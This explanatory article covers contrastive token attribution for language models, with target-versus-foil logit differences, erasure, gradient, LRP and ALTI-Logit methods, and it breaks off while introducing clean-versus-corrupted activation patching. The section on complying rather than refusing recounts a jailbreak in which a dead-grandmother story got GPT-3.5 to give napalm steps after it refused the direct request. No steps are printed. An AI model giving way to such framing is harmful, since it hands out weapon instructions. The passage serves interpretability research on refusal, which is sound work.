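# Contrastive token attribution and its relation to clean-versus-corrupted activation patching

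## Next-token prediction and the question of why one token beat another

Contrastive token attribution is a method for explaining the output of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It scores each word of a prompt by how strongly that word pushed the model towards one next word rather than a named alternative. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some of its internal numbers from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

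### From prompt to next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but the German word *Energieinhalt* is split into three.

A user might type "Can you stop the dog from". Software cuts the text into tokens, here one per word, and replaces each with its embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) learned in training that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer takes in one vector and puts out another, mixing in information from earlier positions. By the upper layers, the vector at "from" can carry information about the dog and the verb "stop". Researchers call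 these intermediate vectors activations. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, according to *Transformers*, a chapter of the same textbook. One token produces about two million numbers at the layer outputs alone.

To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score per token, called a logit. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it produces about 128,000 logits at every step. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

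$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 4 for "barking", 3 for "walking" and 1 for "crying". The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. A system that always takes the most probable token will print "barking". Most chat systems instead draw at random according to the probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and such a system would print "walking" about one time in four. Either way, the system appends the new token to the text and repeats the process.

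Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax divides out the common factor of e^10. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes that only differences between logits carry meaning. A method that explains a prediction by explaining a single logit may therefore be partly explaining a rise that all the logits share, which has no effect on the output.

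### What a token score measures

A token attribution method scores each token in the prompt for its contribution to an output quantity, such as the logit of "barking". The score is positive if the token raised the quantity and negative if it lowered it. Researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, with the prompt's words shaded by the size and sign of their scores.

The most direct way to score a token is to blank it out, run the model again and measure how far the logit falls, but this takes a separate run for every token. Using the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly, takes less computation. If raising one number in the embedding of "dog" from 0.20 to 0.21 lifts the logit of "barking" from 4.00 to 4.03, the gradient at that number is about 3, since the output moved three times as far as the input. A single backward pass gives the gradient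 for every number in every embedding, and gradient-based methods differ in how they combine those thousands of numbers into one score per token.

However, the gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Removing a word is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect accurately. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) therefore treat gradient scores as approximations of the effect of erasing the token.

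### Why "barking"?

The prompt about the dog comes from the same paper. Yin and Neubig gave it to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the model continued with "barking". When they used an ordinary attribution method to explain the choice, they found that the highest score usually goes to the token just before the prediction, in this case "from".

That answer is correct but incomplete. After "stop the dog from", English grammar calls for a verb ending in "-ing" because of the word "from". "Crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", though, so the heatmap explains the predicted word's form but not its meaning.

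Predicting a single token involves several decisions at once, which makes the prediction hard to explain. In the slides for their conference talk, Yin and Neubig break "barking" down into separate decisions: the part of speech, whether the verb describes an action, its ending, whether dogs do it, and whether it is something unwelcome. Each decision may depend on different words in the prompt, and a single set of attribution scores combines all that evidence. This problem arose less often in the tasks for which researchers first used attribution methods. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two outputs, so "why positive?" already means "why positive rather than negative?". A language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, so "why barking?" doesn't specify which alternative to compare it with.

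Yin and Neubig addressed this by naming a specific alternative, following an idea about explanation from philosophy. The token whose prediction needs explaining is the target, and the alternative is the foil. With "barking" as the target and "crying" as the foil, their scores pointed to "dog", since dogs more typically bark than cry. When the foil was "walking", the scores pointed to "stop", which suits unwelcome behaviour better than a harmless walk.

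Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each logit in the three-token example were a plain sum of contributions from the words of the prompt, with "Can", "you" and "the" contributing nothing:

| Prompt token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
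| from | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The word "from" contributes the most to the logit of "barking". But it raises the logits of all three candidates equally, so its contribution cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, leaving only the evidence that separates the two candidates. In a real network, a logit is not a simple sum of contributions from each word. Attribution methods approximate it as one, and shared evidence rarely cancels exactly.

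The quantity at the foot of the last two columns is the logit difference, the target's logit minus the foil's. Because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, the total drops out of their ratio, and the difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{foil}}}$$

A logit difference of 1 makes "barking" 2.7 times as probable as "walking", and a difference of 3 makes it 20 times as probable as "crying". The other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect these ratios. Adding a fourth token, "eating", with a logit of 3.5 would lower the probability of "barking" from 70.5% to 49%, but "barking" would still be 2.7 times as probable as "walking".

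Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use the logit difference to study mistakes on standard benchmarks, with the wrong token as the target and a correct one as the foil. They analyse only cases where the difference exceeds 1. Below that, they reason, the model's lean towards the wrong token is weak, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic can by itself shift the difference by up to about 0.5. They also write the difference in a form that ties it to the model's internals:

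$$z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}} = h \cdot (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{foil}})$$

Here $h$ is the last layer's vector at the last position, and each $w$ is a token's column in the unembedding matrix. Naming a foil therefore means measuring the final vector along the direction that separates the two tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) likewise defines a contrastive explanation by how much each prompt token contributed to the logit difference.

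This sort of comparison, between two possible next tokens after the same prompt, is an output contrast. An input contrast compares two prompts that differ in a chosen detail, such as "Can you stop the dog from" and "Can you stop the baby from". Contrastive token attribution uses an output contrast, while activation patching uses an input contrast, but researchers often measure the effect of patching as a logit difference, which adds an output contrast.

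### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Dog" is also the word most English speakers would pick if asked why "barking" fits better than "crying". That makes the contrastive heatmap easy to believe, but it is not evidence that the model relied on the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

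They illustrate the gap with an imaginary heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon come to trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps and do better at their task. The explanations are useful to them and often plausible, but they don't show which words the model used.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) adds a medical case, also hypothetical. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and explains the prediction by white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor might well accept the explanation and act on it. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a student asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A faithful account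 might be that the model had memorised the answer 120, or computed it by a route no person would take. The student would learn more from "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1", even if the model didn't compute the answer that way.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For a similar reason, they object to scoring explanations against a human list of the words that ought to matter. A model that makes a mistake may have relied on different words, and a faithful explanation has to show them. They also think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which the method fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a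 given model, task or type of input.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. They use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes, and each test relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is especially important for contrastive scores, because naming a foil tends to move the highlights from words like "from" to words like "dog". This makes a heatmap more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

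### Complying rather than refusing

People who check models for dangerous behaviour usually want to explain one specific choice. For example, an auditor who sees a chatbot help with a harmful request wants to know why it complied rather than refused, and cares little about why the reply was in English or began with a capital letter.

An example from Agarwal and colleagues shows how an ordinary explanation can fall short here. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for the steps to produce napalm. The model refused and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the prompt. When they put the same request in a story about a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, the model complied. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the refusal had not really depended on the chemical. The two replies cannot establish that, because "napalm" may have made refusal more likely both times,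 while the grandmother story may have had a stronger effect in favour of compliance. Faithful scores for refusal against compliance, computed on both prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

A chatbot's choice between refusing and complying is fairly easy to express in tokens. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that refusals almost always open with words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and compliant replies with words such as "Sure" or "Here". In that paper's stored replies from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant replies began with "I". Training helps explain this pattern. Developers train a model on pairs of replies to favour one reply over the other, and in a pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the favoured reply begins with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure".

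Refusal and compliance can each begin with more than one token, so the paper on audio models compares two sets of tokens. It divides the total probability of the refusal openers by that of the compliance openers and takes the logarithm. When each set holds a single token, this equals the logit difference. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, with eight tokens in each set.

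The opening words are still only a proxy for the behaviour. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the opener "I can't" began about 88% of a small Llama model's refusals on 11,000 prompts. The probability of that opener was a weaker guide to whether the model would refuse. When a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the opener was more probable on the refused prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some replies also refuse only part of a request, or steer the user elsewhere without apologising. The paper on audio models therefore uses a separate classifier to judge the full replies, and it warns that a change in the first token's logits does not establish that the model's later behaviour changes.

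## Scoring input tokens for a target against a foil

After choosing a target and a foil, such as "Sure" and "Sorry", an auditor estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the difference between their logits. The simplest methods remove a word, or estimate the effect of removing it, and measure only the change in the logits. Other methods trace information through the model's layers. They are more complex but can also show where in the model a word had its effect.

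### Erasure and gradients

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing attribution methods to compare a target with a foil. In their formulas, $\boldsymbol{x}$ is the prompt as a sequence of embeddings, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, $y_t$ is the target and $y_f$ is the foil. $q(y|\boldsymbol{x})$ is the model's output for a token $y$, here its logit.

Contrastive input erasure blanks out one token at a time:

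$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(q(y_t|\boldsymbol{x}) - q(y_t|\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f|\boldsymbol{x}) - q(y_f|\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg i})\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg i}$ is the same prompt with the $i$-th embedding set to zero. The first bracket is how much the target's logit falls when the embedding is zeroed, and the second is the same for the foil. Suppose the full prompt gives "barking" a logit of 7.0 and "crying" a logit of 5.0, and zeroing "dog" lowers them to 5.0 and 4.8. The logits fall by 2.0 and 0.2, so the contrastive score of "dog" is 1.8. A positive score means that the token raised the target's logit relative to the foil's, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

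The other two methods start from the gradient of the logit difference:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t|\boldsymbol{x}) - q(y_f|\boldsymbol{x})\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_{x_i}$ stands for a list of gradients, one for each number in the token's embedding, so $g^*(x_i)$ is a vector of the same length as the embedding. There are two ways to reduce it to a single score. Contrastive gradient × input takes the dot product with the embedding, which means multiplying each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the results. Contrastive gradient norm ignores the embedding and adds up the absolute values of the gradients, a sum known as the L1 norm:

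$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i \qquad\qquad S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1$$

With a gradient of (3, −1) and an embedding of (0.5, 0.2), gradient × input gives 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the gradient norm is 4. With an embedding of (−0.5, 0.2), gradient × input gives −1.7, but the norm is still 4. Gradient × input and erasure scores can be positive or negative, while the gradient norm is never negative. A high norm for "dog" shows that the choice between the two verbs is sensitive to the word, but not which verb the word favours. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

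Gradient × input would give the same score as erasure if the logit difference changed at a constant rate while the embedding of "dog" shrank to zero. Both methods measure the token's contribution against the same reference input, the zero vector.

The choice of reference matters because different references can give different scores, each correct for its own comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). It scores the inputs with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to that point. When the reference is (0, 0), $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get half the credit. When it is (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all the credit because only $x_2$ has changed.

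The same function also shows a weakness of erasure. Setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Gradient × input gives the same scores. Two words that affect the output only in combination can therefore both receive full credit, with or without a foil.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score of a token is its ordinary score for the target minus its ordinary score for the foil:

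$$S^*(x_i) = S_{\text{target}}(x_i) - S_{\text{foil}}(x_i)$$

The erasure formula already has this form because each bracket is an ordinary erasure score. Gradient × input can also be written this way because the gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey list this property, linearity, among the axioms that researchers use to compare attribution methods. Another is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the reference input.

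A new set of invented numbers shows what the two properties give together. The contributions are to the logits of "barking" and "crying", the other prompt words contribute nothing, and both logits are zero at the reference:

| Prompt token | "barking" | "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

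"From" again cancels, and the contrastive scores add up to the logit difference of 2.0. In a real model, the target and foil logits are rarely equal at the reference. If the logit for "barking" were already 0.5 higher than the foil's on a blank prompt, a complete method would divide only the remaining 1.5 among the words.

Subtraction also hides how a token affected each logit. A word that had no effect on either logit would score zero, just as "from" does. "Dog" would still score 1.8 if it had left the "barking" logit unchanged and lowered the "crying" logit by 1.8. An auditor who wants to know whether a phrase encouraged compliance or weakened refusal therefore needs the two separate columns as well as their difference.

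When scoring with gradient norms, the score has to be the norm of the difference between the target and foil gradients, not the difference between their norms. Suppose the gradient at "dog" is (3, −1) for the target and (−1, 3) for the foil. Each has an L1 norm of 4, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But the gradient of the logit difference is (4, −4), which has an L1 norm of 8. Subtracting the norms therefore hides the word's strong effect on the choice.

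Many tools rescale a heatmap so that its scores add up to 1, which causes a similar problem when a contrastive heatmap is built from two ordinary ones. In the table, rescaling would change the contribution of "from" to 0.57 for "barking" and 0.80 for "crying". Subtracting these gives −0.23, as though "from" had favoured "crying", and even "stop" ends up slightly negative. Subtracting the raw scores first and rescaling afterwards avoids this.

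### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

Software often returns log-probabilities instead of logits. Either can be used to compute a contrastive score, because the difference between the target's and foil's logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. This holds for any prompt, including one with a word erased, so erasure and both gradient methods give the same contrastive scores with either.

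For a single token, the choice does make a difference, because its log-probability also depends on the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. With $z$ for logits and $p$ for probabilities, the gradient of a log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

The gradient of a target token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A gradient-based explanation of one log-probability therefore already contrasts the target with a weighted average of all the tokens the model could have produced. Specifying a foil replaces that average with one alternative token.

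Differences between raw probabilities are less reliable than logit differences because other tokens affect them. In a three-word vocabulary with logits of 7 for "barking", 5 for "crying" and 7 for "eating", the first two words have probabilities of 46.8% and 6.3%, a gap of about 40 percentage points. Erasing a prompt word whose only effect was to raise the logit of "eating" from 5 to 7 changes these probabilities to 78.7% and 10.7%, which widens the gap to 68 points. The erased word therefore scores −0.28 on raw probabilities, as if it had favoured "crying". But "barking" is 7.4 times as probable as "crying" both before and after the erasure, so the logit difference correctly gives the word a score of zero.

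A probability-based measure can avoid this by leaving out the other tokens. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, divide the target's probability by the combined probability of the target and the foil, before and after a change to the input:

$$\delta = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} - \frac{q_t}{q_t + q_f}$$

Here $p$ is a probability before the change and $q$ the same probability after it. Each fraction depends only on the logit difference, and $\delta$ always lies between −1 and 1. Equal changes in the logit difference can give very different values of $\delta$. If erasing a word lowers the difference from 2.0 to 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.33. If it lowers the difference from 6.0 to 4.2, $\delta$ is only 0.01, because the target is still much more probable than the foil. A ranking by $\delta$ favours words that can change the outcome, so it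 may rank a word low when it is one of several that each shift the logit difference strongly in the same direction.

### Projecting onto the direction between two classes

Jacovi and colleagues designed their method for classifiers, such as a program that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. As in a language model, the logit difference is $h \cdot u$, where $h$ is the final vector and $u = w_t - w_f$ is the difference between the two answers' weights. The method keeps only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$:

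$$C(h) = \frac{u u^{\top}}{u^{\top} u}\, h$$

For example, let $h$ be (1, 5), with weights of (2, 1) for the target and (0, 1) for the foil. The logits are 7 and 5, and $u$ is (2, 0). Projecting $h$ onto $u$ gives (1, 0), which changes the logits to 2 and 0. The projection removes the 5 that both logits shared and keeps their difference of 2, because the removed part of $h$ is orthogonal to $u$ and so contributes equally to both logits.

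The projection isolates the relevant part of the final vector but doesn't score words. To score words, Jacovi and colleagues hide them with a mask token and measure $\delta$. The projection doesn't affect these scores, because $\delta$ depends only on the logit difference, which the projection preserves.

They also remove concepts from $h$, such as a person's gender, by repeatedly deleting every direction that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. If the prediction doesn't change, the final layer didn't use the concept, although an earlier layer may have.

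The approach can also fix the word or concept and rank the foils. Jacovi and colleagues tried this on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all the content words of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the overlap helped the model choose "follows" over "neither" ($\delta$ = 0.433) but hardly at all over "contradicts" (0.006), two comparisons that a single score for "follows" would have mixed.

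### Context mixing and value zeroing

To trace how a word of the prompt affects the final vector, a method has to account for what happens inside each layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It computes three vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight between two positions is larger when the query at one is a better match for the key at the other, and softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1. The output at a position is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Several of these units, called attention heads, run in parallel. The second part, a feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. The layer adds each part's output to the incoming vector, so information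 can also pass through the layer unchanged.

Context-mixing scores measure how much other tokens contribute to the vector at one position. Attention weights leave out most of the layer, so a token can have a large weight but contribute little because its value vector is tiny. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) compare the length of the vector that attention brings in from other tokens with the length of what the position keeps from its own token. They found that the share from other tokens is well below half in the models they studied, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. An older technique had assumed that attention and the direct route contribute equally.

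Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing, which also accounts for the MLP. To measure how much position $i$ depends on token $j$ in a given layer, they set the value vectors of token $j$ to zero in every attention head and recompute the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original. They leave the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Erasing the whole token at that layer would also change the weights between the remaining tokens, so the score would combine the effect of losing the token's information with the effect of changing the attention weights.

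Doing this for every pair of positions produces one table of scores per layer. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the same procedure and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Researchers multiply the tables of successive layers to connect the final layer with the prompt. This technique is called attention rollout when the tables hold attention weights.

None of these scores uses a target or a foil. Value zeroing measures how far a vector turns, but not whether it turns towards "barking" or "crying". In the two-number example, suppose that zeroing one word changes the final vector from (1, 5) to (0, 5), and zeroing another changes it to about (2.08, 5). Both changes turn the vector by the same angle, so both words score 0.02. But the first word accounted for the whole preference for "barking", since zeroing it lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0, while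 the second weakened that preference, since zeroing it raises the difference to about 4.2.

An added step is needed to make such a score specific to an output. One option is to zero the value vectors, continue the run to the end, and record the change in the logit difference. Another is to combine the mixing scores with a measure of how much each vector adds to the target and foil logits.

### Splitting the logit difference by layer and token

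In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando and colleagues take the second route. Because each layer adds its outputs to the vector it receives, the final vector is a sum of the last token's embedding and everything that the attention and MLP parts have added to it. A logit is the dot product of that vector with a column of the unembedding matrix, so it splits into the same terms:

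$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_l o^l \cdot U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T_j^l(x_j^{l-1}) \cdot U_w + x^0 \cdot U_w$$

Here $U_w$ is the column for token $w$, $x^0$ is the embedding of the last prompt token, and $o^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The vector entering layer $l$ at position $j$ is $x_j^{l-1}$, and $T_j^l$ maps it to the contribution that attention carries from position $j$ to the last position. The formula omits small constant terms for simplicity. With the attention weights fixed at their values on this prompt, the attention output is a sum over positions, so each position has its own contribution to the logit.

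The simplest version adds up these contributions over all layers and assigns the total for position $j$ to the $j$-th prompt word. But by the middle layers, the vector at a position also contains information from earlier words. A refined version, ALTI-Logit, uses a context-mixing score to estimate what share of each vector came from each prompt word, and divides the contributions in those proportions. In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

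Ferrando and colleagues bring in a foil by subtracting its contributions from the target's, which amounts to replacing $U_w$ with $U_w - U_f$. When GPT-2 chose "has" over "have" in one of their sentences, the contrastive scores pointed to "report", the main noun of the subject, which determines the verb's form.

The foil affects only this last multiplication. The mixing shares are the same for every target and foil, which limits how precise the contrast can be. If "dog" and "from" each make up half of a vector that favours "barking" over "crying", each gets half the credit, even if the difference between the two verbs' scores came entirely from "dog".

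ALTI-Logit also does not assign the MLPs' contributions to the prompt words, so the words' scores add up to the logit difference only when those contributions are included. If an MLP combines "stop" and "dog" into a preference for "barking", the result appears as a contribution from that layer, not from either word.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues through the MLPs. It starts with an output score, called the relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time by fixed rules until it reaches the embeddings. The rules are designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer, so that the prompt tokens' scores add up to the output score.

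Most of a transformer's computation consists of linear steps, in which each output is a weighted sum of inputs. For these, LRP divides the relevance of an output in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The input $z_i$ contributes $z_i w_{ij}$ to the output $z_j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of that output. If an output of 2 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −1, and its relevance is 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2, which add up to 4. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

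The remaining steps are nonlinear and need their own rules. An activation function, such as GELU or SiLU, transforms each number in the MLP separately. Each output depends on only one input, so the rule assigns all of the output's relevance to that input.

Normalisation rescales a vector by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its numbers are, so every output depends on every input. The LRP rule treats the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the step linear. Without this rule, much of the relevance can vanish at each normalisation step, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call "relevance collapse" in *RelP*.

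The MLPs of many recent models contain gates, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, as in the function $x_1 x_2$. Gradient × input credits each number with the whole product, so the credits add up to twice the product. The half rule avoids this double counting by crediting each number with half the product.

Attention also multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and versions of LRP differ in how they handle this product. One version treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. A token then gets credit for the information it supplied, but not for its influence on where the model attended. For example, if "stop" mattered mainly because it increased the attention on "dog", this version would credit "dog".

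Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead split the relevance equally between the weight and the value. The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax to the queries and keys, for which they derive the rule

$$R_i = x_i \Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a score entering the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting weight and $R'_i$ is that weight's relevance. This rule doesn't preserve the total. Even when all $N$ scores are zero, softmax gives each token a weight of 1/$N$, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that the relevance of this built-in share belongs to no input. Constants elsewhere in the model absorb relevance in a similar way. The token scores from AttnLRP therefore need not add up to the logit difference.

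Applying these rules layer by layer used to require specialised software. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that ordinary gradient × input produces the same scores if the program treats certain numbers as constants when it computes the gradient. For an activation function $g$, they write the output as

$$\hat{z} = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

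The value is still $g(z)$, so the model's prediction doesn't change. But the gradient is now $g(z)/z$, and multiplying it by the input $z$ passes the relevance on in full, as the rule requires. For a gate, the approach treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradient. On two small models, it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier software for AttnLRP.

The constants in the proof come from the forward run and don't depend on which output we explain, so the LRP calculation is linear in the starting score. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, running LRP on the target-foil logit difference gives the same scores as running it on the target and the foil separately and subtracting.

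Because of these constants, LRP scores in effect describe a simplified model that agrees with the real one on this prompt but would respond differently if the prompt changed. A score of 1.8 for "dog" is a share of the logit difference, and erasing the word might lower the difference by more or less than 1.8. Plain gradients avoid the simplification, but they describe only small changes to the input. In tests by Arras and colleagues, the best version of LRP varied by model, as did whether it beat ALTI-Logit.

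### How many runs each method needs

A forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to logits. A backward pass works from an output back to the prompt and yields gradients or relevance for every token at once. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the methods need roughly the following:

| Method | Signed scores | Passes for one foil | Passes for each further foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive erasure | Yes | $n$ + 1 forward | None |
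| Contrastive gradient norm | No | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 backward |
| Contrastive gradient × input | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 backward |
| Value zeroing | No | $n$ + 1 forward | Does not use a foil |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | 2 forward | None |
| LRP and AttnLRP | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 backward |

Comparing a target with a foil takes no more compute than explaining the target alone, because a single forward pass produces every logit and the foil's logit is subtracted from the target's before the backward pass. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each additional foil. Erasure methods can reuse the same runs for any foil, because each run produces logits for the whole vocabulary.

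But erasure becomes impractical for long prompts. One set of failures Tan and colleagues studied came from GAIA2, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant with access to apps. Those prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so scoring every token by erasure would take more than 12,000 runs for a single prediction.

### A graph of the layers in between

Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for their study of such failures. They take the logit difference between the wrong token and a correct one as the starting relevance, and a single backward pass then gives a relevance vector for every position at every layer:

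$$R_l^{(i)} = h_l^{(i)} \odot \frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h_l^{(i)}}$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the logit difference, $h_l^{(i)}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The gradient is modified to implement the AttnLRP rules. Summing the entries of $R_l^{(i)}$ gives one score for each position and layer. At the embeddings, these scores form the usual heatmap of the prompt.

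The scores show which activations mattered, but not how relevance moved between them. To find the connections, Tan and colleagues take an activation at position $j$ in a later layer and hold its gradient fixed. They multiply the activation by this gradient to get a single number, then run a backward pass from that number to an earlier layer. The result shows how much of the relevance at position $j$ came from each position in the earlier layer. Repeating this for all positions and layers produces a graph with activations as its nodes and flows of relevance as its edges.

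Tracing one position at a time would take $n$ backward passes for every pair of layers. Tan and colleagues instead feed the program $B$ identical copies of the activations and trace a different position in each copy, which reduces the number to $n/B$, rounded up. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a prompt of 252 tokens, processing 16 positions at once cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. With 1,508 tokens, the speedup was smaller. Processing 8 positions at once cut the time from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds, and processing 16 was slower than processing 8.

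The full graph is too dense to read, so they prune it. They drop nodes with a relevance below 0.01 in absolute value. Between each pair of layers, they keep only the fewest edges that together carry at least 85% of the relevance. If five edges carried 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4 units, they would keep the first three. Finally, they discard everything that has no path to the last position in the last layer, where the model makes its prediction.

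One case shows what the graph adds to a heatmap. A small Qwen3 model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have printed "<<", but it printed "First", a word from the instructions, with a logit difference of 5.25. The heatmap showed "First" in the prompt pushing towards the error, and "<<" and "brackets" pushing against it. In the graph, the two sides grew at similar rates until layer 16, where the relevance of "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute value and overtook "First". "First" then made large contributions to the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" made two, and "First" ended with the higher relevance. The graph therefore showed that the correct instruction was still strong in the middle of the model, which a heatmap of the prompt alone couldn't show.

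Because Tan and colleagues add up the numbers within each activation, their graph shows where relevance flowed but not what the activations represented, which limits its use for arithmetic. In one case, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, the model preferred "0" to the correct "1" as the next digit. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the error may require tracing individual numbers inside the activations to find how the model computed the power.

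## Activation patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt

Tan and colleagues' graphs show how relevance moved through a model during a single run, but relevance only estimates what each activation contributed. Activation patching tests an activation directly by replacing it with its counterpart from a run on another prompt.

### Three runs of one model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". It is a perfectly ordinary sentence, and "corrupted" only means that it no longer leads to "Paris". The model runs three times:

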